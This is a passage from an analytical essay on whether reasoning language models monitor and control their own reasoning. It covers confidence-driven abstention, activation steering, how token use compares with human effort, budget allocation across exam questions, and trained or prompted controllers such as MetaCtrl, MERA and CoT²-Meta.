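In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. Its confidence from the first phase predicted which questions it would decline. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Still, confidence alone predicted individual decisions only modestly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106.

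In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering on Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and subtracted the average activations for the low-confidence questions from those for the high-confidence ones. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

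They then used mediation analysis, which statistically divides an effect among the routes that might have produced it. This attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns a given level of confidence into a decision.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, and varied the threshold from 0 to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstentions, and confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions a model declined. From GPT-4o's choices, they estimated the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain:

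threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At a confidence of 80%, this gives about 46%, so GPT-4o often abstained when its instructions told it to answer. It was a poor follower of the rule, but the same confidence did lead to different decisions under different instructions. That is the kind of flexibility a functionalist can require in order to exclude thermostats. (Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.)

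### Does the steering vector presuppose the result?

The third phase is the heart of the causal claim, so it matters how the researchers defined confidence. They ranked the questions by a margin:

margin = probability of the best real option − probability of abstaining

The vector therefore distinguishes between cases where Gemma was far from abstaining and cases where it was closer. It may partly represent how far Gemma is from abstaining, in which case we would expect subtracting it to make Gemma abstain.

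As a precaution, the researchers built both groups only from questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so the vector doesn't directly compare answering with abstaining. Most of the difference between the groups also came from the real options. The average probability of the best option was 0.64 in one group and 0.29 in the other, a gap of 0.35, while the probability of abstaining differed by 0.15. But the probabilities of the five options add up to 1, so a vector that raises one of them will tend to lower the others, whatever it represents.

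The mediation analysis has a more serious problem. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. In the analysis, the shift that steering caused in this same margin accounted for most of the change in abstentions, but that result is largely guaranteed because the margin determines the choice. A vector that only raised the probability of the abstain option would also appear to work through "confidence".

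A cleaner version of the experiment would build the vector from the first phase, where Gemma had no option to abstain, and apply it in the second. The first-phase activations seem to contain the necessary information. A linear probe on them, just before the answer, accounted for 58% of the variation in Gemma's confidence as measured by probabilities and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. If this vector still changed how often Gemma abstained, the effect could not come from having the abstain option present when the vector was built. Kumaran and colleagues chose the second phase because they wanted to build the vector in the same context where they would apply it.

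Their other results don't depend on the vector. Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after controlling for the answer probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reading the answer probabilities alone would not produce this pattern. The evidence is correlational, but together with the fourth phase it makes a reasonable case that something like confidence affects whether these models decline a question.

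It is less clear how much this tells us about reasoning depth. A model abstains once, at a known point, and is given abstaining as an option, whereas a reasoning model can end its trace at any token without being given stopping as an option, and its confidence may change hundreds of times before it stops. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the same kind of control operates during extended reasoning.

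Steering can also change other behaviour in reasoning models. In 2025 Constantin Venhoff and colleagues found directions in the activations of distilled versions of R1 that made the models backtrack or express uncertainty more or less often. However, a model steered towards uncertainty will write more doubtful sentences, and may then reason for longer because those sentences are in its context. In that case the internal state would affect the length of reasoning only through the text, and a controller that merely counted the word "wait" would respond to that text in the same way.

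### Changing confidence partway through a trace

An experiment would settle the matter if it changed a model's internal confidence in the middle of a trace, kept the text fixed, and measured whether the tendency to stop changed in proportion. None of the studies above did this. Sheng and colleagues came closest, but they steered with a vector for question difficulty.

The vector has to come from repeated runs on the same questions, so that difficulty cancels out. Researchers could have a model attempt each question many times, collect its activations just after a candidate answer, and subtract the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones. They should use only points at which the model went on reasoning, so that the vector doesn't simply contrast stopping with continuing. They should also remove any part of the vector that directly raises the score of the end-of-reasoning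 token, because leaving it in would repeat the problem with the abstain option.

Next, they need to confirm that the vector changes confidence. In a separate copy of the run, they could ask the steered model to bet on its current answer. If the vector works, the bets should change while the answer stays the same.

For the main measurement, the software feeds the model a trace that it has already written, adds the vector from a chosen point onwards, and reads the probability of the end-of-reasoning token after each paragraph. The model never gets to write anything new, so it can't respond to its own expressions of doubt. The researchers then estimate β in

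change in log-odds of stopping = β × change in confidence

and compare it with the same relation in traces without steering. Suppose that, in ordinary traces, the log-odds of stopping rise by 0.5 for every 0.10 of confidence. If steering produces the same rise, confidence explains the whole relation. If it produces a rise of only 0.1, four-fifths of the relation comes from things that accompany confidence, such as a boxed answer in the text. Random vectors of the same size should have no consistent effect.

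The toy controllers show what to expect. After 600 tokens on the olympiad problem, the running estimate is 0.42, and it rises by 0.04 with every further 100 tokens. The example assumes that the intervention shifts the estimate at 600 tokens and that the shift lasts. The third column describes a system that stops when it finds certain cues in its own trace, which are set to appear at 1,800 tokens.

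| Estimate after the intervention | State-based controller stops at | Cue-reading system stops at | Question-based controller stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 2,300 tokens | 1,800 tokens | 1,800 tokens |
| 0.42 (no change) | 1,800 tokens | 1,800 tokens | 1,800 tokens |
| 0.62 | 1,300 tokens | 1,800 tokens | 1,800 tokens |
| 0.82 | 800 tokens | 1,800 tokens | 1,800 tokens |

The state-based controller uses 500 fewer tokens for each 0.20 increase in confidence, while the other two don't respond to confidence. The self-representing controller would again match the state-based one.

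A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one. The vector might be wrong, which is why the bets matter. The model might also respond to progress rather than to its level of confidence. A constant shift in confidence would have little effect on a controller that stops when its confidence is no longer rising, because the shift doesn't change how fast confidence rises afterwards.

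Researchers can test for this by changing the trend in the confidence estimate. If they subtract an additional 0.04 with every 100 tokens, the estimate stays at 0.42 however well the work is going. A controller with a fixed threshold of 0.90 would then never stop by itself, while one that follows progress would stop at the next check, after 700 tokens. The test can therefore show whether confidence, progress or neither determines when the system stops.

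## Is reasoning spent where it is worth most?

A system can stop according to its own confidence and still allocate its reasoning badly. The state-based toy controller keeps reasoning until its confidence estimate reaches 0.90, whether the question is a warm-up exercise or one where a mistake would have serious consequences. The value of further reasoning depends on how much it raises the chance of success, how much a right answer matters, and how much the tokens cost. A question's difficulty roughly indicates only the first of these.

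Suppose 500 more tokens cost 0.05. They would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.60 to 0.70 on one question, and from 0.05 to 0.06 on a much harder one. If a right answer to either question is worth 1, the tokens should go to the easier question, where the expected gain is 0.10 rather than 0.01. If a right answer to the harder question is instead worth 20, the expected gain there is 0.20, so the tokens should go to that question. A system that simply reasons longer on harder questions would favor the harder question in both cases, which is the wrong choice in the first.

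### Human thinking time and model tokens

One way to judge how models distribute their reasoning is to compare it with how people distribute their time. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that the length of a model's reasoning trace predicts how long people take, both across problems within a task and across tasks. The published version covers seven tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and relational reasoning. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives the correlations as 0.34 to 0.89.

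Three critics replied in the same journal in 2026. Marin Dujmović objected that a correlation in behaviour doesn't establish a similar mechanism, according to Han-yu Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026). (A different Wang built the stopping rule from entropy.) The objection is clearly right, though limited.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the trace. They ran gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, on six of the seven tasks under five conditions, from no trace to high reasoning effort. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six tasks. The model also used about as many tokens to add single-digit numbers as double-digit ones, although people take longer to add double-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models have trained on data in which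 harder problems come with longer demonstrations, and may just be reproducing that pattern.

This result doesn't undermine the correlation, but it is evidence against the claim that the tokens were well used. If a model is nearly as accurate without its trace, the trace was worth almost nothing, and a system that chose computations by their worth would have skipped most of it. But an average over a whole task can hide gains on its hardest problems, and a model that already gets everything right can't improve. Wang found that every reasoning model was at ceiling on the arithmetic problems in de Varda's data.

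Yueqing Hu (not the Hu who tested models on puzzles with hidden variables) questioned whether the number of tokens in a trace measures how much work the problem took, since the tokens may be "performative scaffolding", a form of writing that training rewarded. De Varda and colleagues replied to Dujmović that the alignment is a phenomenon worth explaining, and to Vankov and colleagues that traces are linked to accuracy and capture key dimensions of a problem's complexity. Wang reads these replies as a defense of the alignment that leaves its explanation open.

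Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule out the possibility that a model might write more on certain forms of syllogism only because it has learned that those forms are hard. Abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence, has no such forms. In one of Arthur's 160 items, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The reader has to decide why: Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or his phone rang during a performance.

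Arthur timed 120 people on these items and ran seven reasoning models on them. After he controlled for item length, the correlation between tokens and human time ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. These correlations are similar to de Varda's for syllogisms (0.43) and relational reasoning (0.27 according to Arthur, which is below the range given above). Averaging over 25 runs raised the correlation for the smaller gpt-oss model from 0.41 to 0.55, so such correlations are weak partly because single runs are noisy. Arthur also found that more effort raised accuracy on the hardest third of the items, a kind of gain that a task average can hide.

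DeepSeek-V3, which had not been trained to reason, also showed the correlation when Arthur told it to think step by step. Its correlation of 0.20 was not significantly different from R1's 0.33. Perhaps any model that writes out its reasoning about an ambiguous story needs more words when both explanations sound plausible. However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found no general correspondence between reasoning tokens and human response times, although the relation was in the expected direction for o4-mini.

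This is reasonable evidence that models reason longer on problems people find hard, but a question-based controller would do the same. To tell whether the extra reasoning is worthwhile, we need to know what happens once a system is stuck on a hard problem.

### Registering difficulty and allocating effort

Wang separates *difficulty registration*, which is sensitivity to how hard problems are, from *deliberation allocation*, which is how a system distributes further work once it has met the difficulty. For example, two students can agree on which puzzles are hard and both spend longer on them on average, yet one gives up quickly on the puzzles she can't solve, while the other works on them at length and still gets them wrong.

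Wang reanalysed data released by de Varda and colleagues, using three tasks and six open-weight reasoning models, including R1. The main task is a set of 400 visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. On these puzzles, the models' token use increased with difficulty, but only weakly, with rank correlations between a model's tokens and human time ranging from 0.16 to 0.30.

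To study allocation, Wang compared successful with failed attempts on the same puzzle. In simplified notation, the regression is

log(duration) = puzzle + system + β × right + γ × right × model

where "right" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and "model" is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The puzzle term absorbs differences in difficulty. β is then how much longer people's successful attempts last than their failed ones, and γ is how far the models differ from people in this respect. Wang estimated γ at −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Since e^(−0.66) is about 0.52, the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for the models as for people.

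Separate fits for people and models show the direction of each. A positive number means that successful attempts were longer.

| Task | People | Models | γ, joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | +0.24 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On the visual puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful traces were about 21% shorter than their failed ones. Many of the human failures look like people giving up, since the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid. The slowest quarter had a median of 79, so people sometimes kept working and still failed. Adjusting for the number of edits halved the link between success and time, which suggests that successful attempts took longer partly because people did more work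 in them.

The models' failed traces also differed in content from successful ones of equal length. They contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" on the visual puzzles, and more repeated phrases on the relational problems. On the visual puzzles, the four models with enough data got between 80 and 95% of their scored answers wrong, so they wrote their longest traces on attempts that mostly failed.

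Relational reasoning is an exception. In the separate fits, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models. The joint fit gives the opposite result for models, because it estimates each problem's difficulty mainly from the much larger human sample. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so neither result for models is strong evidence.

A more serious limit in all three tasks is that each model attempted each problem only once, so the "same puzzle" comparison is between different models. If weaker models tend to both write more and fail more, failed attempts will have longer traces even if no model persists too long by its own standards. The human data have a similar gap, because they don't identify who made which attempt, and patient people may be better at puzzles. We therefore can't infer any one system's stopping rule from these population-level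 numbers.

Closed models may show the same pattern. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds on surgery questions it answered correctly and 2.5 seconds on those it got wrong. But this comparison is across different questions, so it can't separate persistence from difficulty, as Wang's regression was meant to do.

Even if one model did reason longer on its failed runs, it could still be monitoring itself. The state-based toy controller would also reason longer on failed runs, because it continues while its confidence is low. A good policy can also produce long failures. If another 5,000 tokens rescue one stuck attempt in five, four of the five longer traces will end in failure, but the extra reasoning may still be worth it. Wang makes this point too, and attributes the difference between people and models to what each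 expects from further work or how much each values it. A person wants to get on with the day, while a model may have been trained without any penalty for length.

### One budget for twenty questions

A shared budget supplies the missing penalty, since tokens used on one question can't be used on the others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The model saw all the questions, their point values and a single budget of reasoning tokens at the start, and had to maximize its total score. It could work on the questions in any order, skip some and come back to others. It then answered in a separate turn that didn't count towards the budget.

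They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two distilled from R1 and three from the Qwen3 family, and the preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They gave every model the same 50 sets of questions for each exam length, varying the order of the questions and the points each was worth. The table shows how the number of tokens a model used on a question correlated with the question's position in the exam, difficulty and point value, averaged over the seven models. The correlation with position controls for difficulty, and vice versa.

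| Tokens on a question, correlated with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order until they ran out of tokens. In the 20-question exams, the open-weight models did substantial work on 40% of the questions, and V4 Flash on 23%. Fan and colleagues had assigned the point values at random, and these values had almost no effect on which questions the models spent tokens on or attempted first.

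Working in order would do no harm if the early questions happened to be the best ones to attempt. To check this, Fan and colleagues let each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, and calculated

value density = points / tokens used

or zero if the model got the question wrong even then. A 12-point question that takes 3,000 tokens yields 4 points per thousand, while a 5-point question that takes 500 yields 10 and should come first. In the 10-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the questions the models worked on overlapped by 59% with an equally large set of the densest ones, exactly what chance would give. They overlapped by 76% with the set that came earliest. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed with the larger budget.

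Question order mattered most when the hard questions carried the fewest points. Putting those questions first, instead of the easy, high-point ones, lowered the two V4 models' scores by 16 to 19 percentage points. The questions were the same in both orders, so a model that sorted them by point value would have lost little.

Advising the open-weight models to plan spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the questions worth most. With a prompt stating that questions differ in difficulty and cost and that the budget should be allocated wisely, they covered 54% of the 20-question exam instead of 40%. But they still mostly followed the order of the exam, and the correlation between tokens and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Splitting the budget evenly worked better on long exams. All seven models scored an average of 5 points higher on the 20-question exams when they solved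 each question separately with a twentieth of the budget.

The token counts are approximate. The model writes one continuous trace, and Fan and colleagues assigned all the text after each question label to that question until the next label appeared. If the model briefly mentioned question 7 while working on question 3, some of the tokens spent on question 3 could be counted toward question 7. To limit such errors, they counted a question as attempted only if it received at least 200 tokens or came up in two separate stretches. The remaining errors would add noise to the correlations, but they could hardly produce the collapse in coverage or the lower scores.

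Another possible explanation is that the models can't track how much of the budget is left. R1 struggled to keep to budgets stated in its prompt. This may explain why later questions get so little of the budget, but not why point values have so little effect, because a model can start with the most valuable questions without tracking the budget. The strongest current models might still give a different result, since the experiment included none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

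Fan and colleagues also interpret the difficulty row as evidence that the models react to difficulty once they have started a question, rather than deciding in advance which questions should get more tokens. That may be true, but the fall in correlation from 0.33 to 0.11 is weak evidence for it. When about half the questions in an exam, both hard and easy, receive no tokens, the correlation between tokens and difficulty has to shrink regardless of why the model stopped where it did.

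### Learning to solve or skip

The results of these exams are hard to reconcile with the claim by Hu and colleagues that "resource rationality" emerges from extended reasoning itself. In their puzzles about hidden variables, the models did seem to write more where it was useful. Output length grew steadily with the number of variables and trials, and was greater for logical functions that make candidates hard to rule out. R1 stayed near perfect accuracy throughout, while DeepSeek-V3, when told to give only the answer, soon fell to about chance. So the written reasoning was clearly useful on this task, unlike on most of those Vankov and colleagues tried.

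The two results are compatible because the puzzles came one at a time. A model that just works through its method until it has an answer will write more on a bigger puzzle, and it seems to allocate its tokens well as long as nothing else needs them. In the exams, working on each question until it is finished uses tokens that other questions need.

Training may be able to break the habit. Fan and colleagues describe a method from 2026, ROI-Reasoning, that trains models to solve or skip questions under one cap on tokens, although the model still has to take the questions in a fixed order. The underlying problem is what computer scientists call a *knapsack problem*, after the hiker who has to choose which items to pack when each has a weight and a value. The rule for a good solution is roughly

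solve the question if (chance of success × points) / tokens needed > λ

where λ is the number of points that a token would earn elsewhere in the exam. Suppose a model has 3,000 tokens and four questions it can certainly solve.

| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 1,000 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,000 | 5 |

The model scores 10 if it works in order and solves questions 1 and 2, but 19 if it skips question 1 and solves the other three. A fixed order is no disadvantage here, because the model knows from the start how much reasoning each question will take. It is a disadvantage when the model has to find out by trying, because the model can't leave a question that turns out harder than expected and return to it with whatever reasoning budget is left at the end.

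A model that learned this rule would allocate its reasoning much better than the models in the exams, but it might be no more metacognitive on the functional view. The full title of ROI-Reasoning includes the phrase "pre-computation meta-cognition", so the judgment comes before the work. Moran and Whiting found that judgments at that stage mostly reflect how hard a question is for all models. A table of each question type's typical chance of success and the tokens needed could therefore be enough to make decent choices about which questions to solve or skip. To improve on the table, the model would have to detect when an attempt was going worse than usual, and move on.

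### Do people do any better?

A defender of metacognitive control can reply that people also monitor themselves and still allocate effort badly. A model may be doing the same, so wasted tokens don't prove that it has no controller.

This reply works against the strongest version of the deflationary view, because we can't use the exams or Wang's regression to distinguish a poor policy or an inaccurate signal from a complete lack of monitoring.

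But people who labor in vain still change what they do when the stakes change. They exert more control when good performance is rewarded more, and they lower their standards faster under time pressure or when incentives are low. The models in the exams barely reacted to the points, so the first thing to check is whether the points influence their reasoning depth at all, rather than how well that influence is calibrated.

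Even then, the only missing connection might be the one to the stakes. The state-based toy controller has no input for stakes, yet it monitors itself well. The exam results therefore count most heavily against calling these models metacognitive controllers on the decision-theoretic view, or on a functionalist view that requires the same confidence to lead to different decisions when the stakes change. They hardly matter if the definition requires only monitoring and control. Language models can also respond to such instructions. GPT-4o abstained more often when Kumaran and colleagues raised the confidence it needed to answer, although it followed the rule poorly.

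### Changing the price of tokens

An experiment could settle this by keeping the questions identical, changing the price of tokens or the value of a right answer, and checking whether the system's stopping point shifts as the value of computation predicts. Setting the price in advance would also remove the objection that almost any behaviour is optimal at some price.

The prediction is easy to work out for the question types in the earlier table of fixed allotments, where the chance of a right answer after t tokens is 1 − e^(−t/s). If a right answer is worth v and each token costs c, the best allotment is

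t = s × ln(v / (cs))

or zero if cs is at least v. Suppose v is 1 and the price doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

| Type of question | s | Tokens at the old price | Tokens at the new price | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 200 | about 780 | about 640 | 18% |
| Moderate | 1,000 | about 2,300 | about 1,600 | 30% |
| Hard | 3,000 | about 3,600 | about 1,500 | 58% |
| Nearly hopeless | 9,000 | about 950 | 0 | 100% |

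A system that responds only to difficulty would not change its allotments. One that has merely learned to be brief when someone mentions cost might cut every trace by a third. A system that weighs the price of further reasoning against its expected benefit would cut hard questions far more than routine ones, and would now spend slightly less on them than on moderate questions. The formula also provides a check. Only the ratio of v to c matters, so doubling both the value and the price should leave every allotment unchanged. A model that reasons longer whenever the prompt says a question is important, regardless of the price, would fail this check.

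Real questions don't follow such a neat curve, so the researchers would have to measure it. Wang proposes a way to do this, which is to assign runs of the same model on the same problem to different token budgets at random and estimate

P(right | do(budget = b), model, problem)

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the reasoning budget. Using the lengths of the model's own runs would distort the curve, because runs that have gone wrong tend to last longer. With one such curve per problem, the researchers can calculate the best stopping point for any penalty on extra reasoning before they look at where the model stops by itself.

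The price has to appear in the prompt, because changing a software setting may not have the effect it appears to have. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, requested ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens from several models and recorded how many they used. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every ceiling, because the service that passed on the requests converted the number into an effort level. R1 exceeded the lowest ceiling in 79% of its runs. Researchers would have misread both models if they had plotted stopping against the requested ceiling, so they need to count the tokens each run used.

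Researchers also need to know whether the model responds to the stated token penalty at all, since mentioning a charge of 0.0002 in the prompt may have no effect on it. A simple check is to set the penalty so high that any reasoning would lose more points than it could gain. A model that follows the instructions should then answer at once. If it writes 3,000 tokens anyway, its failure to respond to smaller changes in the penalty could be a failure to follow instructions, and we would learn little about how it weighs the benefits of further reasoning.

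Success would not prove self-monitoring either, because the price is in the prompt, where a question-based controller can read it. Repeated runs on the same question can distinguish that controller from one that monitors its own progress. Take the earlier problem, in which half the runs finish after 600 tokens and the other half need 1,800. At the original price of 0.0001 per token, a controller that can't follow its own progress does best by always allowing 1,800. At 0.0005, it does best by always stopping at 600, which earns 0.20 on average instead of 0.10. A controller that can tell when it has finished should use 600 tokens on the short runs and 1,800 on the others at both prices. Even at the higher price, it should continue an unfinished run, because another 1,200 tokens cost 0.60 and are certain to produce an answer worth 1.

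## Does the system choose between strategies, and does the control carry over to new cases?

Sometimes an unfinished run isn't worth continuing, even with unlimited tokens, because the method is wrong. A model that tries to solve a geometry problem with coordinates may end up with equations it can't solve, and another 1,000 tokens on the same equations won't help. It could instead check its setup, go back to an earlier step, split the problem into parts, try an argument from symmetry, or give up. A system that only sets its reasoning depth decides whether to continue, while the controller in Ackerman and Thompson's account of human reasoning also decides how to continue.

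Control should also work on tasks the model wasn't trained on. Training on competition mathematics might teach a model to check its work after every long multiplication. That habit is useful in mathematics, but it doesn't help the model decide when to use a method it has never tried. Estimating how well each method works would help, because the model could do the same for a new method after a few attempts.

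Several recent systems claim this kind of control. The table shows how three of them work.

| System | What it monitors | What it can do | Where its rule comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCtrl | The problem and the text of another model's trace | Leave the reasoner alone, ask for brevity, ask it to skip ahead, ask it to conclude | Reinforcement learning on correctness and length |
| MERA | The model's own trace | Write itself advice to continue, reconsider or stop | Imitation of another model's advice |
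| CoT²-Meta | Scores for every step of several partial solutions | Expand, prune, repair, stop or abstain | Formulas and thresholds set by hand |

### A trained controller for a frozen reasoner

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a 4-billion-parameter controller to supervise a 7-billion-parameter reasoner distilled from R1, keeping the reasoner's weights fixed. When the reasoner pauses at the end of a paragraph, the controller reads the problem and the trace so far and picks one of four actions. Three of them add a sentence to the trace, such as a request to keep only the essential derivation, and the fourth, "continue", adds nothing. The reasoner then resumes.

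For each training problem, the controller supervised eight attempts and received

reward = 1 + 0.5 × (longest − length) / (longest − shortest) if the answer is right, and −1 if it is wrong

where "longest" and "shortest" refer to the correct attempts at that problem. Correct attempts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. A short wrong answer earns no more than a long one, so the controller gains nothing by cutting off a run that would fail anyway.

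Wen and colleagues trained the reasoner only on mathematics problems, but they report that its output also became 58.2% shorter in science and 72.1% shorter in code. They report a 47.3% reduction for mathematics, though that figure is an average over three sets of mathematics problems and the science set. Accuracy rose from 32.8% to 42.4% on the science questions and from 38.4% to 42.3% on code. The rise from 50.0% to 56.7% on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition may be luck, since it amounts to two problems and all eight variants of the method that they tried scored 44% or less there.

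Training changed the controller's choices. On the hardest problems in one mathematics set, the untrained controller chose brevity 87% of the time and "continue" less than 1% of the time. After training, it chose "continue" 77% of the time. General ability did not make up for a lack of this training. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the controller, accuracy on another set of competition problems fell from 73.5% to 53.0%.

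The ablations are less helpful for judging whether the controller monitors the reasoning. Wen and colleagues varied the reward, the controller's size and when it could act, but didn't train a version that sees only the problem. In one of their examples, the controller seems to respond to the trace. It instructs the reasoner to conclude once the reasoner has found that a sum of roots of unity is −1, and the reasoner uses 957 tokens instead of 7,043. In another, about how many handshakes six witches and ten sorcerers exchange, the instruction to conclude comes before the reasoner has multiplied six by ten, so the controller could have based its decision on the question alone.

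All four actions also concern length. When Wen and colleagues added a fifth, which prompts the reasoner to check its work, accuracy fell and traces grew longer on all five problem sets they tested. A single reward at the end of a long run may make it hard to learn when a check is worthwhile. MetaCtrl therefore provides good evidence that a small model can learn to shorten another model's reasoning, but no evidence that it can choose between strategies.

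### Controllers with more strategies

In *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking*, Ha, Pu and colleagues (2026) put both levels into one model. Their method, MERA, divides the trace into tagged reasoning and control segments. To make the training data, they ran a reasoning model on about 5,000 mathematics problems and interrupted it at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". At each interruption, Llama-3.3-70B evaluated the reasoning so far and suggested what to do next, and the reasoning model continued from there. They then trained the reasoning model to write both kinds of segment itself.

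A second stage of training uses reinforcement learning and updates only the control segments. The reward depends on how closely each segment matches Llama's version in meaning, as judged by GPT-4o, and on whether the tags are in order. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the stages had these effects, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 7,488 |
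| Imitation of the tagged traces | 73.2% | 5,580 |
| Imitation, then standard reinforcement learning | 74.7% | 6,078 |
| Imitation, then training on control segments only | 76.0% | 4,680 |

Training the control segments separately therefore helped. The trained model also wrote fewer but longer control statements on the 2024 competition problems, 17 per problem instead of 44. But the reward depends on agreement with Llama, so if Llama approved a wrong answer, the model was rewarded for approving it too. A better test would reverse the verdict in a control segment, check whether the reasoning that follows changes, and count how often the verdicts are right. Until someone runs this test, we can apply "metacognitive" more confidently to the format of MERA's output than to its abilities.

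MERA also shortened reasoning on law, engineering and physics questions, which it hadn't trained on. Accuracy rose by two to three percentage points in each field, but each field had only 100 questions, so the gain is two or three more correct answers.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CoT²-Meta*, offer the widest range of actions and use no training at all. Their system builds a tree of partial solutions. It extends a promising one under up to three prompts, which ask the model to continue directly, to break the problem into parts, or to verify the work so far. The same model then scores every step from 0 to 1 for relevance to the problem, logic and self-correction:

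step score = 0.2 × relevance + 0.5 × logic + 0.3 × self-correction

value of a partial solution = 0.6 × average step score + 0.4 × stated confidence

The software prunes partial solutions whose value is below 0.35 and accepts an answer once the value reaches 0.90. If an otherwise promising solution has a step that scores below 0.5, the model rewrites everything from that step on. When choosing which partial solution to expand next, the software adds a bonus for those it has seldom visited.

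Taken literally, these numbers mean that the system never accepts a flawless solution early. The self-correction score rewards a step for catching an earlier mistake, and a flawless solution has none, so each step scores at most 0.7. Even with full confidence, the solution's value is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82, which is too low for early acceptance. The scoring model may give higher scores than this, but the system used 15.2 of its 16 permitted calls on average, so it seldom stopped much before the limit.

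On mathematics problems, the full system scored 92.8%, compared with 89.2% for the best rival method, with 16 calls each. (Elsewhere in the paper, Ma and colleagues report 77.1% for 500 problems from the same benchmark, also with 16 calls, so the absolute figures should be treated with caution.) Removing the step scores lowered accuracy to 86.5%. Removing pruning lowered it to 88.2% and nearly doubled the number of tokens. Accuracy was 88.5% when the system repaired every solution instead of only the promising ones with a weak step. These results support the claim that the scores help direct the search.

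The experiments don't show that the system can match strategies to problems. It can try all three prompts and keep whatever scores best, so it doesn't have to predict which will work. None of the ablations removes a prompt. The system does transfer to two other models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a small Qwen model, but it has learned nothing that could have failed to transfer.

*Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) also builds the structure into its prompts, which take a model through the psychologist Ann Brown's cycle of planning, monitoring and evaluation. Successful self-corrections tripled, but part of that improvement may be due to the prompts, just as a checklist would be partly responsible if a person improved as much by following it.

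### One system or two?

MetaCtrl consists of two models, so it isn't obvious what "system" refers to. The external controller that Cao and colleagues built around Claude Sonnet raises the same problem.

One answer is that MetaCtrl and its reasoner are metacognitive as a pair, because the functional definition doesn't require the two levels to share weights. A brain still monitors itself when the monitoring happens in a different region from the reasoning. If someone sold MetaCtrl and its reasoner as one product, users would see a single system that reasons longer on some problems than on others, and they would be right to say that it sets its own depth.

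The other answer is that one system is supervising another, so the reasoner has no metacognition and the controller's knowledge is about a different system. A teacher who tells a rambling student to get to the point controls the student's thinking without making the student any better at monitoring it. The controller in MetaCtrl reads only text that anyone could read. Zakharova objects on the same grounds to calling a model introspective when it judges its own temperature setting from its output.

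Without further training, the controller shortened the output of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 53.7%, while average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.1%. It also worked on a reasoner built from Llama. It must therefore have learned mostly about reasoning traces in general, such as what a finished argument looks like. It could still be tracking how a particular run is going, just as a thermometer that works on any patient measures the temperature of the one using it.

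The controller can't track differences between reasoners that don't appear in the text. Suppose two reasoners write the same 600 tokens and get stuck at the same point, but the stronger one would recover 60% of the time and the weaker one 10%. MetaCtrl's controller has the same input in both cases, so it chooses between its actions with the same probabilities, even if it should let the first reasoner continue and stop the second. Wen and colleagues found that it intervened at different rates for different reasoners, for example in 20.9% of its decisions on competition problems for the distilled R1 and 13.2% for the larger Qwen3 model. But the reasoners also write different traces, so the different rates aren't evidence that the controller tracks their abilities.

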